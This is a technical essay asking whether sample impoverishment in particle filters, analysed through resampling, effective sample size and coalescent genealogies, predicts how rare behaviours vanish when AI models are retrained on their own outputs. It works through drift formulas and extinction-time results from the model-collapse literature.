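# Does sample impoverishment in particle filters predict the loss of rare behaviours in AI models retrained on their own outputs?

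## The two loops and what a prediction would have to get right

A particle filter is an algorithm that tracks an unknown quantity, such as the position of a ship, with a finite set of weighted guesses called particles. As observations arrive, the algorithm copies the particles that fit them and discards most of those that do not, a step called resampling. Engineers use particle filters to locate cars, aircraft, underwater vessels and robots. After many rounds of resampling, the set can hold many copies of very few distinct particles. This well-known fault is called sample impoverishment.

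Recursive training means fitting each AI model partly or wholly to samples from the previous one. Developers do this on purpose when they train on synthetic data, and by accident when they collect web pages that earlier models wrote. A generation is one round of sampling from a model and fitting its successor. Rare outputs disappear here too, so an output that the first model gave once in ten thousand attempts may never come from the tenth model.

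Both loops repeatedly reduce a distribution to a finite sample, but it is less clear whether this similarity is useful. Particle filters have more than thirty years of theory behind them, much of it about keeping the particles varied. If sample impoverishment and the loss of rare behaviours were the same process, people who retrain models could borrow most of that theory.

### Tracking a boat with a compass

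Suppose someone on a headland wants to track a boat using only a compass. The compass gives the boat's bearing, with a small error, but not its distance, so a slow boat close in and a fast one far out can produce the same run of bearings. Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993) used a version of this problem to introduce the modern particle filter, which they named the bootstrap filter, in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*.

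1. Guess. Scatter N particles over the bay. Each is a complete hypothesis, with a position, a speed and a heading.
2. Weight. Take a bearing. For each particle, compute how probable that bearing would be if the boat really were there. Divide by the total over all particles, so that the weights sum to one.
3. Resample. Draw N particles from the present set, with replacement, each with a probability equal to its weight. A particle of weight w gets Nw copies on average; many particles get none.
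4. Move. Advance every particle by its own speed and heading, and add a small random disturbance for wind and steering. Then go back to step 2.

The filter fails without the resampling step. Gustafsson's *Particle Filter Theory and Practice with Positioning Applications* explains that the particles would then be independent simulations, with nothing to steer them back towards the observations, and that one of them would eventually carry nearly all the weight. The usual measure of this concentration is the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas, 2024) describes resampling as discarding the particles with negligible weight and copying the heavy ones. The copies are identical until the random disturbance in step 4 separates them. Gordon and colleagues warn that without this disturbance,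 all N samples may rapidly collapse to a single value.

In Gordon and colleagues' simulation, the particle filter located the target with 4,000 particles after some initial uncertainty and tracked it through 24 time steps. The extended Kalman filter, then the standard method, uses a single bell-shaped estimate instead of a set of guesses, and it diverged. But the plain four-step algorithm could not track the target with so few particles, so they added jitter to the resampled values, an early form of what later writers call rejuvenation.

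The term "sample impoverishment" is used in more than one sense. Gustafsson applies it to the case in which one particle has all the weight. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), which uses particle filters to guide the reasoning of language models, distinguishes degeneracy, in which most weights become negligible, from impoverishment, in which the resampling used to correct degeneracy fills the set with duplicates. This narrower sense of impoverishment is the one that resembles what happens to retrained models.

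If the bearings locate the boat precisely, the particles should crowd together. Narrowing is a fault only when they crowd more tightly than the bearings warrant. The correct distribution for the particles changes as new bearings arrive. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas prove, under a strong assumption about the weights, that the bootstrap filter's error in approximating it is at most a constant divided by the square root of N, where the constant depends on the number of time steps. In recursive training, the correct distribution is that of the original data, which doesn't change, so no narrowing is warranted.

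### Training a model on its own outputs

Recursive training follows the same four steps, though it is easier to start the cycle at a different point. The initial guesses are a set of real training examples. Fitting a model to them is the move step, because the model can produce outputs that resemble the examples without repeating them. The next step, weighting, is optional. A developer may filter the outputs, keep those that raters prefer, or sample at a low "temperature", a setting that favours likely words over unlikely ones. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point out that low temperatures remove rare outputs from the corpus on which the next model will train. In the final step, resampling, the developer draws a finite number n of outputs, which become the next training set.

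Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, reduces this to a minimal model. Outputs fall into a fixed list of types. Each generation draws n outputs from the parent, optionally adds m real ones, and sets the child's probabilities equal to the frequencies in the pooled sample. With no real data and no selection, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard account in population genetics of how gene frequencies change by chance alone. A type with probability p in one generation then has a frequency in the next with mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. This random change, which favours no type, is called drift.

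A particle filter with equal weights does the same thing in step 3, with N in place of n. The two loops are therefore identical in this step, and any theorem about the step in one loop also applies to the other.

Sampling error also accumulates when there are no discrete types to lose. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) treats recursive training as a random walk, in which the sample size determines the length of each step and the fitting procedure determines its direction. In the simplest case, the learner estimates only the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of one. Each generation of n samples adds 1/n to the variance of the estimate, so after T generations the variance is T/n.

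### The experiment behind the phrase "model collapse"

Most people who know of the problem learned of it from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, they had the model predict the next 64. The predictions formed a dataset the same size as the original, and they trained the next model on it. They continued to generation nine and ran the whole experiment five times.

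They measured performance by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 on the Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after. When later generations saw no original data, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly. But the second setting used ten passes through the data and the first used five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original data.

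Shumailov and colleagues also scored the generated texts with the original model, which had been trained on real data. Over the generations, more of the output consisted of sequences to which this model assigned high probability, but a long tail of sequences it would never have produced also grew. By generation nine, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers distinguish early collapse, in which a model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variance. They name finite sampling as the primary cause and the limits of the network and its training procedure as secondary causes.

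The experiment is not a clean test of drift. The models generated text by five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each point. This favours common wording, which is a form of selection. In addition, perplexity is an average over whole texts, so it does not show what happens to any one rare kind of output across generations.

Later work has disputed how general the finding is. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that the most alarming results come from assuming that each generation's data replace all earlier data. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove for bell-curve data that any fixed share of real samples in each new batch prevents collapse if the earlier data stay in the pool.

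### Which parts correspond

The table compares the two loops part by part. "Exact" means exact for a plain copier (a learner whose output probabilities equal the frequencies in its training set) when nothing selects among the outputs.

| Particle filter | Recursive training | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | Training example | Exact | Both are items that a random draw copies or leaves out. With ordinary text the match loosens, since one text can show many behaviours |
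| Number of particles, N | Synthetic sample size, n | Exact | Both set the variance of a frequency, p(1 − p)/n |
| Weight | Selection | Loose | The arithmetic is the same, but a weight measures fit to an observation, while selection can reward anything |
| Random motion | The learner's generalisation | Loose | The designer of a filter chooses the motion; nobody chooses exactly how a network generalises |
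| Observation | Fresh real data | Loose | An observation reweights particles that are already there; real data put new examples into the set |

The last row obscures the largest difference. In the boat example, a new bearing can never create a particle. If no guesses remain near the true position, the bearing can only favour the least bad of those left. A batch of real text, however, can contain the lost item itself. In this respect, fresh data are closer to immigration, as Gilestro calls them, than to anything in the basic filter.

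The row on motion matters because real networks do not simply copy their training data. Gilestro ran several small networks through the generational loop and compared them with an exact reference. Two sequence generators were smoothing learners, which gave probability to items they had never seen and collapsed more slowly than drift predicts. An image model was a sharpening learner, which put extra probability on the most common outputs and collapsed faster. A filter's random motion can roughly imitate the smoothing but has no obvious equivalent for the sharpening.

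### What counts as a rare behaviour

In this comparison, a rare behaviour is a kind of output with small probability p under a stated distribution of prompts. Proofs by contradiction, for example, are rare if the prompts are everything people ask a chatbot, but common if the prompts are exercises in number theory. Saying that a model has "lost" a behaviour therefore means little without specifying the prompts.

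In a single generation, a behaviour with probability p appears np times on average in a sample of n outputs, and the chance that it does not appear at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. If p is one in ten thousand, the behaviour is absent from about nine in ten samples of 1,000 outputs. A sample of 100,000 contains about ten instances on average, and the behaviour is almost never absent.

### Direction, rate and remedy

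Saying that sample impoverishment "predicts" the loss of rare behaviours could mean that it correctly predicts the direction of change, the rate of change, or which remedies work. These are separate claims that need different evidence.

A prediction about the direction of change has to specify which quantity is changing. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications, including rising error, shrinking variance, vanishing tails and the appearance of invented data. These measures can move in opposite directions. In the bell-curve example of Shumailov and colleagues, the variance shrinks to zero while the error grows without limit, because the estimated mean drifts away from the true mean.

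Under drift, a rare behaviour disappears from most lineages of models but by chance becomes common in a few, so its average frequency over many parallel lineages stays at p. A sharpening learner, or a filter that selects against the behaviour, lowers that average. A decline in rare outputs therefore does not by itself show drift, and telling the causes apart requires repeated runs. Plain copying also cannot explain the long tail of novel errors in the *Nature* experiment, because a copier never produces anything that was absent from its training set. The comparison can cover those errors only through the loose row on motion.

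To predict the rate of loss, one would have to state in advance how many generations it will take. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for the time at which repeated sampling first eliminates some type, using only the sample size, the number of types and their starting probabilities. They then trained a small neural network on sequences that moved at random among 30 states and retrained it on its own predictions, with 100,000 samples a round. Across 100 random seeds, the first state vanished after 310.5 generations on average, and the distribution of these times lay very close to the formula's curve, with no parameter adjusted to fit. The match is impressive, though in this setting every state and its probability can be written down beforehand. They leave large language models to later work.

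A rate also has to be stated for a particular event. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected time until a copier has only one type left is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. They estimate that with as much text as the public internet holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This is reassuring about total collapse but gives almost no information about how soon a rare behaviour will be lost. A behaviour that supplies one example per generation has more than a one-in-three chance of being absent from the next sample. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect some real tail data to be lost, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

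The comparison would have practical value if remedies for particle filters also worked in retraining. Drawing more samples is one remedy that rests on a row of the table where the two loops match exactly. Gordon and colleagues mention the "brute force" option of using an enormous number of particles. Xu and colleagues show that in training, the sample must grow faster than linearly with the generation number to keep the estimation error bounded, and faster still if the estimator has a substantial bias. The other remedies depend on rows where the match is loose. Jitter works for tracking a boat because a position ten metres off is still possible, and the next bearing will weed out the bad positions. But a random change to a sentence may produce something that is no longer a sentence, and in a training loop such failures stay in the data unless the developer adds a step to remove them.

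## How a particle filter loses variety

Sample impoverishment is a side effect of resampling, the step that corrects weight degeneracy. Weight degeneracy occurs when a few particles come to hold nearly all the weight. Without resampling, each new bearing multiplies a particle's weight by the probability of that bearing given the particle's state, so small advantages compound. A particle that fits each bearing 10% better than its neighbour has 117 times the neighbour's weight after 50 bearings. Fearnhead and Künsch (2017) note in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* that most or all of the particles soon lie where the true distribution has little mass. Koskela, Johansen and colleagues (2019) write in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* that in most cases the variance of the estimates then grows exponentially with the number of steps.

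Resampling fixes this by turning weights into numbers of copies. It adds no information and, as Fearnhead and Künsch point out, makes the estimate of the current state slightly worse, because it replaces exact weights with random counts. The benefit comes later, when copies of a high-weight particle move apart and follow different possible paths. But the set holds only N particles, so each extra copy of a high-weight particle replaces some other particle.

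### One round of resampling

The draw in step 3 of the boat filter is called multinomial resampling. To do this, Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2016), in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, lay the N weights end to end along a line of length one, so that particle i occupies a stretch of length wᵢ. They then pick N points on the line, independently and at random, and copy the particle whose stretch contains each point.

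Resampling loses variety even when all the weights are equal. If N particles are drawn with replacement, the probability that a given particle is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. One round therefore keeps about 63% of the distinct particles and fills the other places with duplicates.

Each later round of resampling leaves fewer of the original particles with living descendants. Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, give the expected number of distinct parents of q particles, in a filter with N equally weighted particles, as N − N(1 − 1/N)^q. Using each result as the next q, about 47% of the original particles have living descendants after two rounds, 37% after three and 2% after 100, which is about 20 of an original 1,000.

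### Effective sample size as a rate of shared ancestry

Uneven weights speed up the loss of variety. The effective sample size (ESS), which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures by how much. It ranges from N when the weights are equal down to one when a single particle has all the weight. Four particles with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an ESS of about 1.9.

The sum of the squared weights is also a probability. Take any two particles after a round of multinomial resampling. One of them is a copy of particle i with probability wᵢ, and so, independently, is the other. Both are copies of particle i with probability wᵢ². Adding over all the possible parents gives

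P(same parent) = w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N² = 1/ESS.

In the four-particle example, two copies share a parent 52% of the time. Engineers usually use the ESS to measure how good the current estimate is, but Koskela and colleagues use its inverse as the rate at which family lines merge.

If the ESS stays the same in every round, the probability that two particles have different ancestors r rounds ago is (1 − 1/ESS)^r. With 1,000 equal weights and 100 rounds, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the weights are uneven enough to reduce the ESS to 100, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

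The calculation is exact for equal weights but approximate for uneven ones. Copies of one parent start from the same place, so they tend to gain or lose weight together, which can make lines merge sooner. Under conditions described below, Koskela and colleagues prove that for very large N the shape of the family tree no longer depends on where the particles are, if time is measured by the rate of mergers.

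The 90% figure is consistent with only about twenty ancestors surviving in the same filter. After 100 rounds, about twenty families of unequal size fill the set. Two particles picked at random usually come from different families, even though about 980 of the original particles have no descendants. Comparing random pairs of a plain copier's outputs would therefore miss most of its loss of variety, and the rare types would be among the first to disappear.

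### How far back the common ancestor lies

If the filter runs long enough, all its particles descend from a single ancestor. Their family tree then has a trunk, which is one line of descent, and a crown of recent branches. Jacob and colleagues prove that, for N particles, the expected depth of the crown is at most a constant times N log N rounds, however long the filter has run.

The proof requires multinomial resampling in every round. It also requires the probability of any observation, given any state, to lie between √ε and 1/√ε for some fixed ε, so no bearing can come close to ruling out a position. The paper acknowledges that this excludes even the standard textbook case of linear motion with bell-curve noise. Still, in 500 simulated runs of a plankton model, the size of the tree grew with N much as the theory predicts.

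Their proof replaces the real filter with one whose lines merge more slowly. In the replacement, each particle picks its parent without regard to weight with probability ε, and otherwise gets a parent to itself, so the proof no longer has to track the weights. The resulting bound has a loose constant, 1 + 8/ε. For 1,000 particles with equal weights (ε = 1), the bound is about 62,000 rounds. The constant also grows as the weights become less even, although uneven weights should make lines merge faster. Jacob and colleagues call this dependence unrealistic. The bound guarantees that the early variety will be gone by a certain time, but it is a poor estimate of when the variety will actually disappear.

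Koskela and colleagues get closer to a forecast by following a fixed number of particles, n, from a much larger set. As N grows, their family tree approaches the Kingman coalescent, a model from population genetics in which every pair of lines merges at the same rate. When k lines remain there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so with equal weights the next merger takes about 2N/(k(k − 1)) rounds. Adding up these waits until one line is left gives

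expected rounds back to the common ancestor ≈ 2N(1 − 1/n).

For 1,000 particles this is about 2,000 rounds if n is large, and the last two lines take half of that time to merge. Single runs vary widely, with a standard deviation slightly greater than N rounds.

For uneven weights, the theorem gives only upper and lower bounds on the expected time. It requires every weight, before normalisation, to lie between 1/a and a, and the random motion to be independent of the starting point to within a factor ε. In practice, the second condition restricts the proof to bounded spaces. The expected time then lies between roughly 2Nε⁴/a⁴ and 2Na⁴/ε⁴. With a = 2 and ε = ½, the upper bound is about 65,000 times the lower. The theorem therefore shows that the time is proportional to N, but bounds the constant only loosely.

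Koskela and colleagues simulated a filter with 8,192 particles on a problem that breaks both conditions, with 1,000 runs for each of four resampling schemes. The average depth of the tree stayed proportional to N even when they traced the ancestry of every particle, which suggests that the N log N bound could be tightened to N.

These numbers fit Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion that total collapse is remote. If a plain copier drew 100,000 outputs per generation with no selection, it would take around 200,000 generations for all its outputs to descend from a single ancestor. Particular types disappear sooner, and the calculation is in the next section.

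### Gentler ways to resample

Much of the loss comes from making the N picks independently. Douc and colleagues compare three schemes that avoid this while still giving particle i an average of Nwᵢ copies:

- Stratified resampling cuts the line into N equal segments and picks one random point in each.
- Systematic resampling uses N evenly spaced points and shifts the whole row by one random amount.
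- Residual resampling guarantees each particle the whole-number part of Nwᵢ, then fills the remaining places at random.

When the weights are equal, all three methods copy every particle exactly once, so none is lost. Their advantage over multinomial resampling is smaller when the weights differ. A particle with half the average weight survives systematic resampling 50% of the time and multinomial resampling about 39% of the time.

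Douc and colleagues prove that stratified and residual resampling never add more variance than multinomial resampling. Systematic resampling has no such guarantee. In their counterexample, the particles alternate between two values, A and B. If the A particles together have a quarter of the weight, A gets either half of the resampled particles or none, with equal probability, depending on the single random shift. A value with 25% of the weight can therefore vanish in one round, however many particles there are. Shuffling the particles beforehand largely removes the problem, and Douc and colleagues regard such cases as rare.

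The gentler resampling schemes slow the merging of family lines but don't stop it. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (Brown, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) studies a class of schemes that includes systematic resampling and some forms of residual resampling. For any given set of weights, lines merge no faster under these schemes than under multinomial resampling. If the weights are bounded and some technical conditions hold, the family tree approaches the same Kingman coalescent as under multinomial resampling, but on a slower time scale.

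A developer who samples a language model's outputs independently is doing multinomial resampling. Other resampling schemes need a list of every candidate and its weight, and nobody has such a list for all the texts a model could write. These schemes could still help a developer choose from a pool of outputs the model has already produced.

Another way to preserve variety is to resample less often. Many filters resample only when the ESS falls below some fraction of N. *Parameter Estimation, Model Reduction and Quantum Filtering* (2009) gives two-thirds as a rule of thumb and identifies no threshold as best in general. Vallivaara, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance*, use 95% in their robot simulations. No lines merge between resamplings, but the weights become less even, so each resampling merges more lines.

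A particle filter that resamples only when its effective sample size (ESS) falls below a threshold would never resample while its particles have equal weights. Recursive training, by contrast, draws a new finite sample in every generation, even when nothing is wrong with the old one. A well-designed filter would therefore avoid the kind of drift that occurs in an unfiltered training loop.

### State, path and parameter

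The harm from shared ancestry depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose the compass on the headland sits slightly crooked, at a constant but unknown angle. Each particle now includes a guess at this angle as well as a position and a speed. The same set of particles can give estimates of very different accuracy for where the boat is now, where it was an hour ago, and how crooked the compass is.

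The filter does best on the boat's current position, because the random disturbance in the move step separates the copies. Fearnhead and Künsch explain that variety returns quickly if this disturbance is large compared with the spread of the correct distribution, and not at all if the motion is deterministic. *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* (Kantas, Doucet and colleagues, 2014) adds that in many models the influence of the starting point fades exponentially. The error in estimating recent states then stays bounded however long the filter runs. Particles that share an ancestor from 2,000 rounds ago do not harm these estimates if they have since spread out.

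However, small random motions move particles only a short distance. One of Vallivaara and colleagues' test environments is a square where a robot cannot tell four locations apart, so a good filter should keep particles at all four. If resampling removes every particle from the robot's true location, small random steps will not bring them back, and the filter may need to scatter some particles again. The filter can therefore lose a whole region of possible current states even while the remaining particles look varied.

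The position an hour ago is harder to recover. The move step changes only present positions, so each resampling discards some histories and nothing replaces them. Kantas and colleagues call this loss, known as path degeneracy, a fundamental weakness of particle methods, because a filter with any fixed number of particles cannot describe the whole path accurately once the path is long enough. In *Efficient particle-based online smoothing in general hidden Markov models*, Olsson and Westerborn (2014) observe that an estimate covering a long record eventually depends on practically a single draw, and that its variance grows as the square of the elapsed time. In *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Time-Discretised Markov Jump Processes via Exchangeable Particle Gibbs*, Yang, Chapman and Sherlock (2026) generated 100 paths in one run of a related filter, traced them back from the end, and found that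 most shared the same early history.

The angle of the compass is a fixed parameter. The filter draws N guesses at the start and never moves them, so the number of distinct values can only fall. According to *Statistical modelling of individual animal movement* (2016), impoverishment is rarely serious for an animal's changing location, but each resampling leaves fewer of the original values of a fixed parameter. *The Extended Parameter Filter* (2013) states that resampling eventually leaves only one set of values, which is very unlikely to be correct. *On off-line and on-line Bayesian filtering for uncertainty quantification of structural deterioration* (2022) calls impoverishment the greatest obstacle to estimating such parameters with particle filters.

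Some narrowing is correct here, because more bearings determine the angle more precisely. *Parameter Learning and Change Detection Using a Particle Filter With Accelerated Adaptation* (2018) separates justified from excess narrowing by comparing a filter's distribution for a fixed parameter with the theoretical one. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which ranges from zero to one. As observations accumulated, the statistic approached one, so the two distributions had almost no overlap. The filter had settled on a single value after finitely many observations, when the correct distribution still had some width. That value was just the best of the initial guesses, none of which was necessarily exact.

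### The closest match for a retrained model

Of these targets, the fixed parameter is the closest match for a model's distribution of behaviours. The distribution the model should reproduce stays the same across generations, and no physical process like the boat's motion creates new variety of the right kind. Under plain copying, a type that is missing from one sample has probability zero from then on, just as a discarded guess at the compass angle never returns. Discarded past paths never return either, but they are a weaker match because a filter can lose them and still track the boat well, whereas a copier that has lost a behaviour can no longer produce it.

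The match is weaker for real networks. A smoothing learner in effect adds a little random motion to the parameter. Fearnhead and Künsch's condition for the boat suggests comparing the size of this motion with the variety that sampling removes. The motion also has to reach the behaviours that disappeared, and the robot in the square shows that motion alone does not ensure this.

Another difference is that the compass has only one true angle. The particles express uncertainty about it, so a filter should discard wrong values. A model, however, should produce the whole range of behaviours, each at its own frequency, so any permanent loss is an error. Fresh real data can also restore lost behaviours, whereas a new bearing cannot restore angles the filter has discarded.

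Particle filters and models retrained on their own outputs also lose variety at different speeds. When a filter estimates a fixed parameter, every observation changes the weights, so the parameter values are under constant selection. In recursive training without filtering or preference ratings, all outputs count equally, so the effective sample size is the full sample size n and family lines merge as slowly as multinomial resampling allows. Collapse times from parameter estimation are therefore likely to underestimate how long an unfiltered training loop takes to collapse. They become more relevant when a developer keeps only the best-rated outputs.

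Finally, the ancestry theorems require each particle to have exactly one parent. A model that only copies its training examples meets this condition, because each output comes from one example. A neural network fits all its examples together, so a sentence it writes may depend on thousands of them. It then has no exact meaning to say that two outputs share an ancestor, and a prediction about the network has to concern something an experimenter can count, such as how often a type of output appears.

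## How repeated copying removes rare categories

The simplest measure is the share of a model's outputs in one category. If the model only copies earlier outputs at random, without favouring any category, this share changes by exactly the same rule as in an equally weighted particle filter or the Wright–Fisher process.

If k of the current N outputs, particles or gene copies belong to a category, each of the next N draws has probability k/N of belonging to it, so the category's next count follows a binomial distribution. This rule alone determines how the count changes, so any given sequence of counts has the same probability in all three processes.

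Standard training can produce a model that simply copies the frequencies in its training data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a next-word predictor with separate weights for every context (the words just before the one it predicts). It shows that training this predictor with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, gives each next word a probability equal to its frequency after that context in the training data.

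*Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2012) studies such chains, in which a learner estimates a model from a teacher's samples and then passes its own samples to a student. In the simplest case, each learner flips the previous learner's biased coin N times and makes a new coin whose bias equals the share of heads. Eventually a coin gives only heads or only tails, and every later coin does the same. Gilestro lists four groups that independently recognised such chains as genetic drift.

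### One round of copying

A category's count is the sum of N independent draws, each of which adds 1 with probability p and has variance p(1 − p). The count therefore has mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). Dividing it by N gives the category's new frequency, which has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N.

Rare categories are at risk because their random fluctuations are large compared with their size, even though nothing here pushes them downwards. With N = 10,000, the frequency of a category with a probability of 10% typically changes by about 3% of its value in a round, while that of a category with a probability of 0.1%, which gets ten copies on average, changes by about 32%. A few low counts in a row can eliminate the rarer category permanently.

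### Diversity falls slowly

Population geneticists measure diversity by heterozygosity, H. For a model, H is the probability that two random outputs belong to different categories, which equals one minus the sum of the squared category probabilities.

As in a filter with equal weights, two outputs of the new model share a parent with probability 1/N, and then they must match. Otherwise they come from two separate draws from the old model, which differ with the old probability H. Each round therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/N:

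expected H after t generations = H₀(1 − 1/N)ᵗ.

Seddik and colleagues prove this formula for their word predictor, and Gilestro's simulations match it to within 0.5%.

With N = 10,000, H falls by only 1% in 100 generations, while about four-fifths of the categories that began at one in a thousand disappear (calculated below). Losing any one of these categories barely changes H because it appears in only about 0.2% of random pairs.

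### The chance of loss by a given generation

To find the chance that a category has disappeared by generation t, work backwards. If it has j copies in generation t − 1, the next sample misses it with probability (1 − j/N)ᴺ, or about e⁻ʲ. But j is random too. If the category had i copies one round earlier, j roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean i, the usual distribution for counts of rare events. Averaging e⁻ʲ over that distribution gives exp(−i(1 − e⁻¹)). So one step back, the number that multiplies the count has changed from 1 to 1 − e⁻¹. Call this number g. Every further step back replaces g with 1 − e⁻ᵍ, which leads to

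P(lost by generation t) ≈ exp(−Np gₜ), where g₁ = 1 and gₜ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₜ).

This recursion comes from Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. When g is small, 1 − e⁻ᵍ is close to g − g²/2. The value of 1/g then grows by about one half each round, so gₜ approaches 2/t and the formula becomes

P(lost by generation t) ≈ exp(−2Np/t).

Benati and colleagues derive this second formula differently. They treat the frequency as a quantity that changes continuously and at random, with variance p/N per generation, and apply William Feller's 1951 result for when such a quantity first reaches zero.

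The table applies both formulas to a behaviour with p = 0.001 and N = 10,000, so the first sample contains ten copies on average. The last column shows the behaviour's average frequency in the lines of models where it survives. This is p divided by the simple formula's chance of survival, because the average over all lines stays at p.

| Generation | Chance of loss, simple formula | Chance of loss, recursion | Average frequency in lines that keep it |
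|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 18% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 37% | 40% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 82% | 82% | 0.55% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 98% | 5% |

The simple formula underestimates early losses because it treats the number of copies as continuous, so the number must pass through fractions of a copy before reaching zero. A real count can drop from two to none in one round. The error is largest in the first generation. For a category with one expected copy, the formula gives a 14% chance of immediate loss, but the correct figure is 37%.

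In both formulas, p and N appear only as the product Np, the expected number of copies. A category's chance of being lost therefore depends on its count, not its share of the data. That chance reaches one half after roughly 2.9 generations per initial copy, or about 29 generations for ten copies and 2,900 for a thousand. Suresh and colleagues likewise conclude that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. They consider this slow, but it is slow only for common words.

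These formulas are approximations, but Suresh and colleagues also prove bounds. In the example, theChance that the behaviour survives to generation 100 is between 18% and 45%. In their simulations, the true value is close to the lower bound. The earlier bounds of Seddik and colleagues, which concern total collapse to a single category, only narrow the chance of survival to between 0.4% and 100%.

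Suresh and colleagues also tested their bounds on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with models that produced a million words or word pieces per generation. They proved the bounds only for models that store single-word frequencies, but the bounds also closely followed the share of the vocabulary that survived in models that use the preceding words to choose the next one.

### When the first category disappears

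Someone with a long list of categories may want to know when the first of them will disappear. Benati and colleagues multiply the survival chances of all the categories:

P(no category lost by generation t) ≈ ∏ᵢ (1 − exp(−2Npᵢ/t)).

Integrating this probability over all t gives the average time of the first loss.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the categories drift independently. This is not exactly true, because the probabilities add up to one, so a gain for one category is a loss for the others. Even so, Benati and colleagues prove that their average equals an earlier result by Baxter and colleagues that takes this constraint into account. The earlier formula sums a term for every subset of the categories, which is about a billion terms for 30 categories, while the new one needs only 30 factors.

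To check the law, Benati and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 categories, with a million samples per generation. The first category disappeared after 45.6 generations on average, compared with a predicted 46.4. The distribution of times also matched the formula, within the variation expected by chance.

Forty-six generations is very early for a sample of a million. The same formula would have given roughly 4,000 generations if the 100 categories had been equally common. The starting distribution was uneven, and its few rarest categories brought the first loss forward even though its entropy was 90% of the maximum. Benati and colleagues note that distributions with the same entropy can have very different extinction times. Forecasting the first loss requires knowing the frequencies of the rarest categories, which are also the hardest to estimate from data.

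The law is less accurate when there are few categories or few samples. With three or four categories, its predicted average differed from the simulated average by about 9%. With five equally common categories and fewer than 200 samples per generation, the simulated times differed measurably from the predicted distribution. Benati and colleagues attribute these errors to treating the number of copies as continuous when it changes only in whole numbers. Whole training sets have far more than 200 examples, but the part that concerns one particular prompt may not.

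### How a rare behaviour can take over

Suppose 1,000 developers start with the same model and retrain it separately, each drawing 10,000 outputs per generation. The model shows some behaviour once in a thousand outputs. By generation 100, about 820 developers have lost the behaviour. The average over all 1,000 is still 0.1%, so the other 180 average about 0.55%, or 55 occurrences per sample instead of ten. None of them selected for the behaviour, but a developer who looked at only one of these 180 lines might conclude that the training favoured it.

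The behaviour's average count keeps rising in the lines where it survives. After t generations that average is roughly t/2, whatever the starting count, as long as t is much larger than the starting count and much smaller than N.

A plain copier eventually has only one category left, so the behaviour's frequency ends at either zero or one. Its average is still p, so it must end at one with probability p. In the example, about one developer in 1,000 eventually has a model that produces only the rare behaviour. Shumailov and colleagues use this result in their account of late model collapse.

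The same result follows from the family tree of a particle filter. With no selection, every member of the first sample is equally likely to become the common ancestor of all later outputs. On average, a share p of that sample shows the behaviour, so the behaviour eventually spreads to every output with probability p and otherwise disappears.

Takeover is very slow, however. Crutchfield and Whalen use formulas that the geneticists Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta derived in the 1960s for the average time to each outcome. In lines where a rare behaviour takes over, it takes about 2N generations on average, or 20,000 here. In lines that lose the behaviour, the loss takes an average of −2Np ln p/(1 − p) generations, or about 138. Half of all lines have lost it by about generation 29, but a minority lose it much later, which raises the average.

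Seddik and colleagues prove that the time until a single category remains is at least of order N generations and at most of order N². For N = 10,000 and a varied starting distribution, that is between about 10,000 and 100 million generations. Their simulations, with samples of 10 to 400, suggest that the true time is close to the lower end. This agrees with the figure of about 2N generations for the most recent common ancestor in a filter with equal weights.

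### Drift in Doyle, Austen and Darwin

In practice, generated text rarely replaces all earlier text. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, considers a text of M words. A model rewrites a fraction α of them each generation. If α = 1 and the model stores only word frequencies, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process.

Riis first assumes that the words that stay are chosen at random. A word's expected frequency again stays the same from one generation to the next. A word that fills k of the M places eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/M and eventually fills all M places with probability k/M. These probabilities don't depend on α, so partial replacement changes only how quickly the word reaches one of these outcomes.

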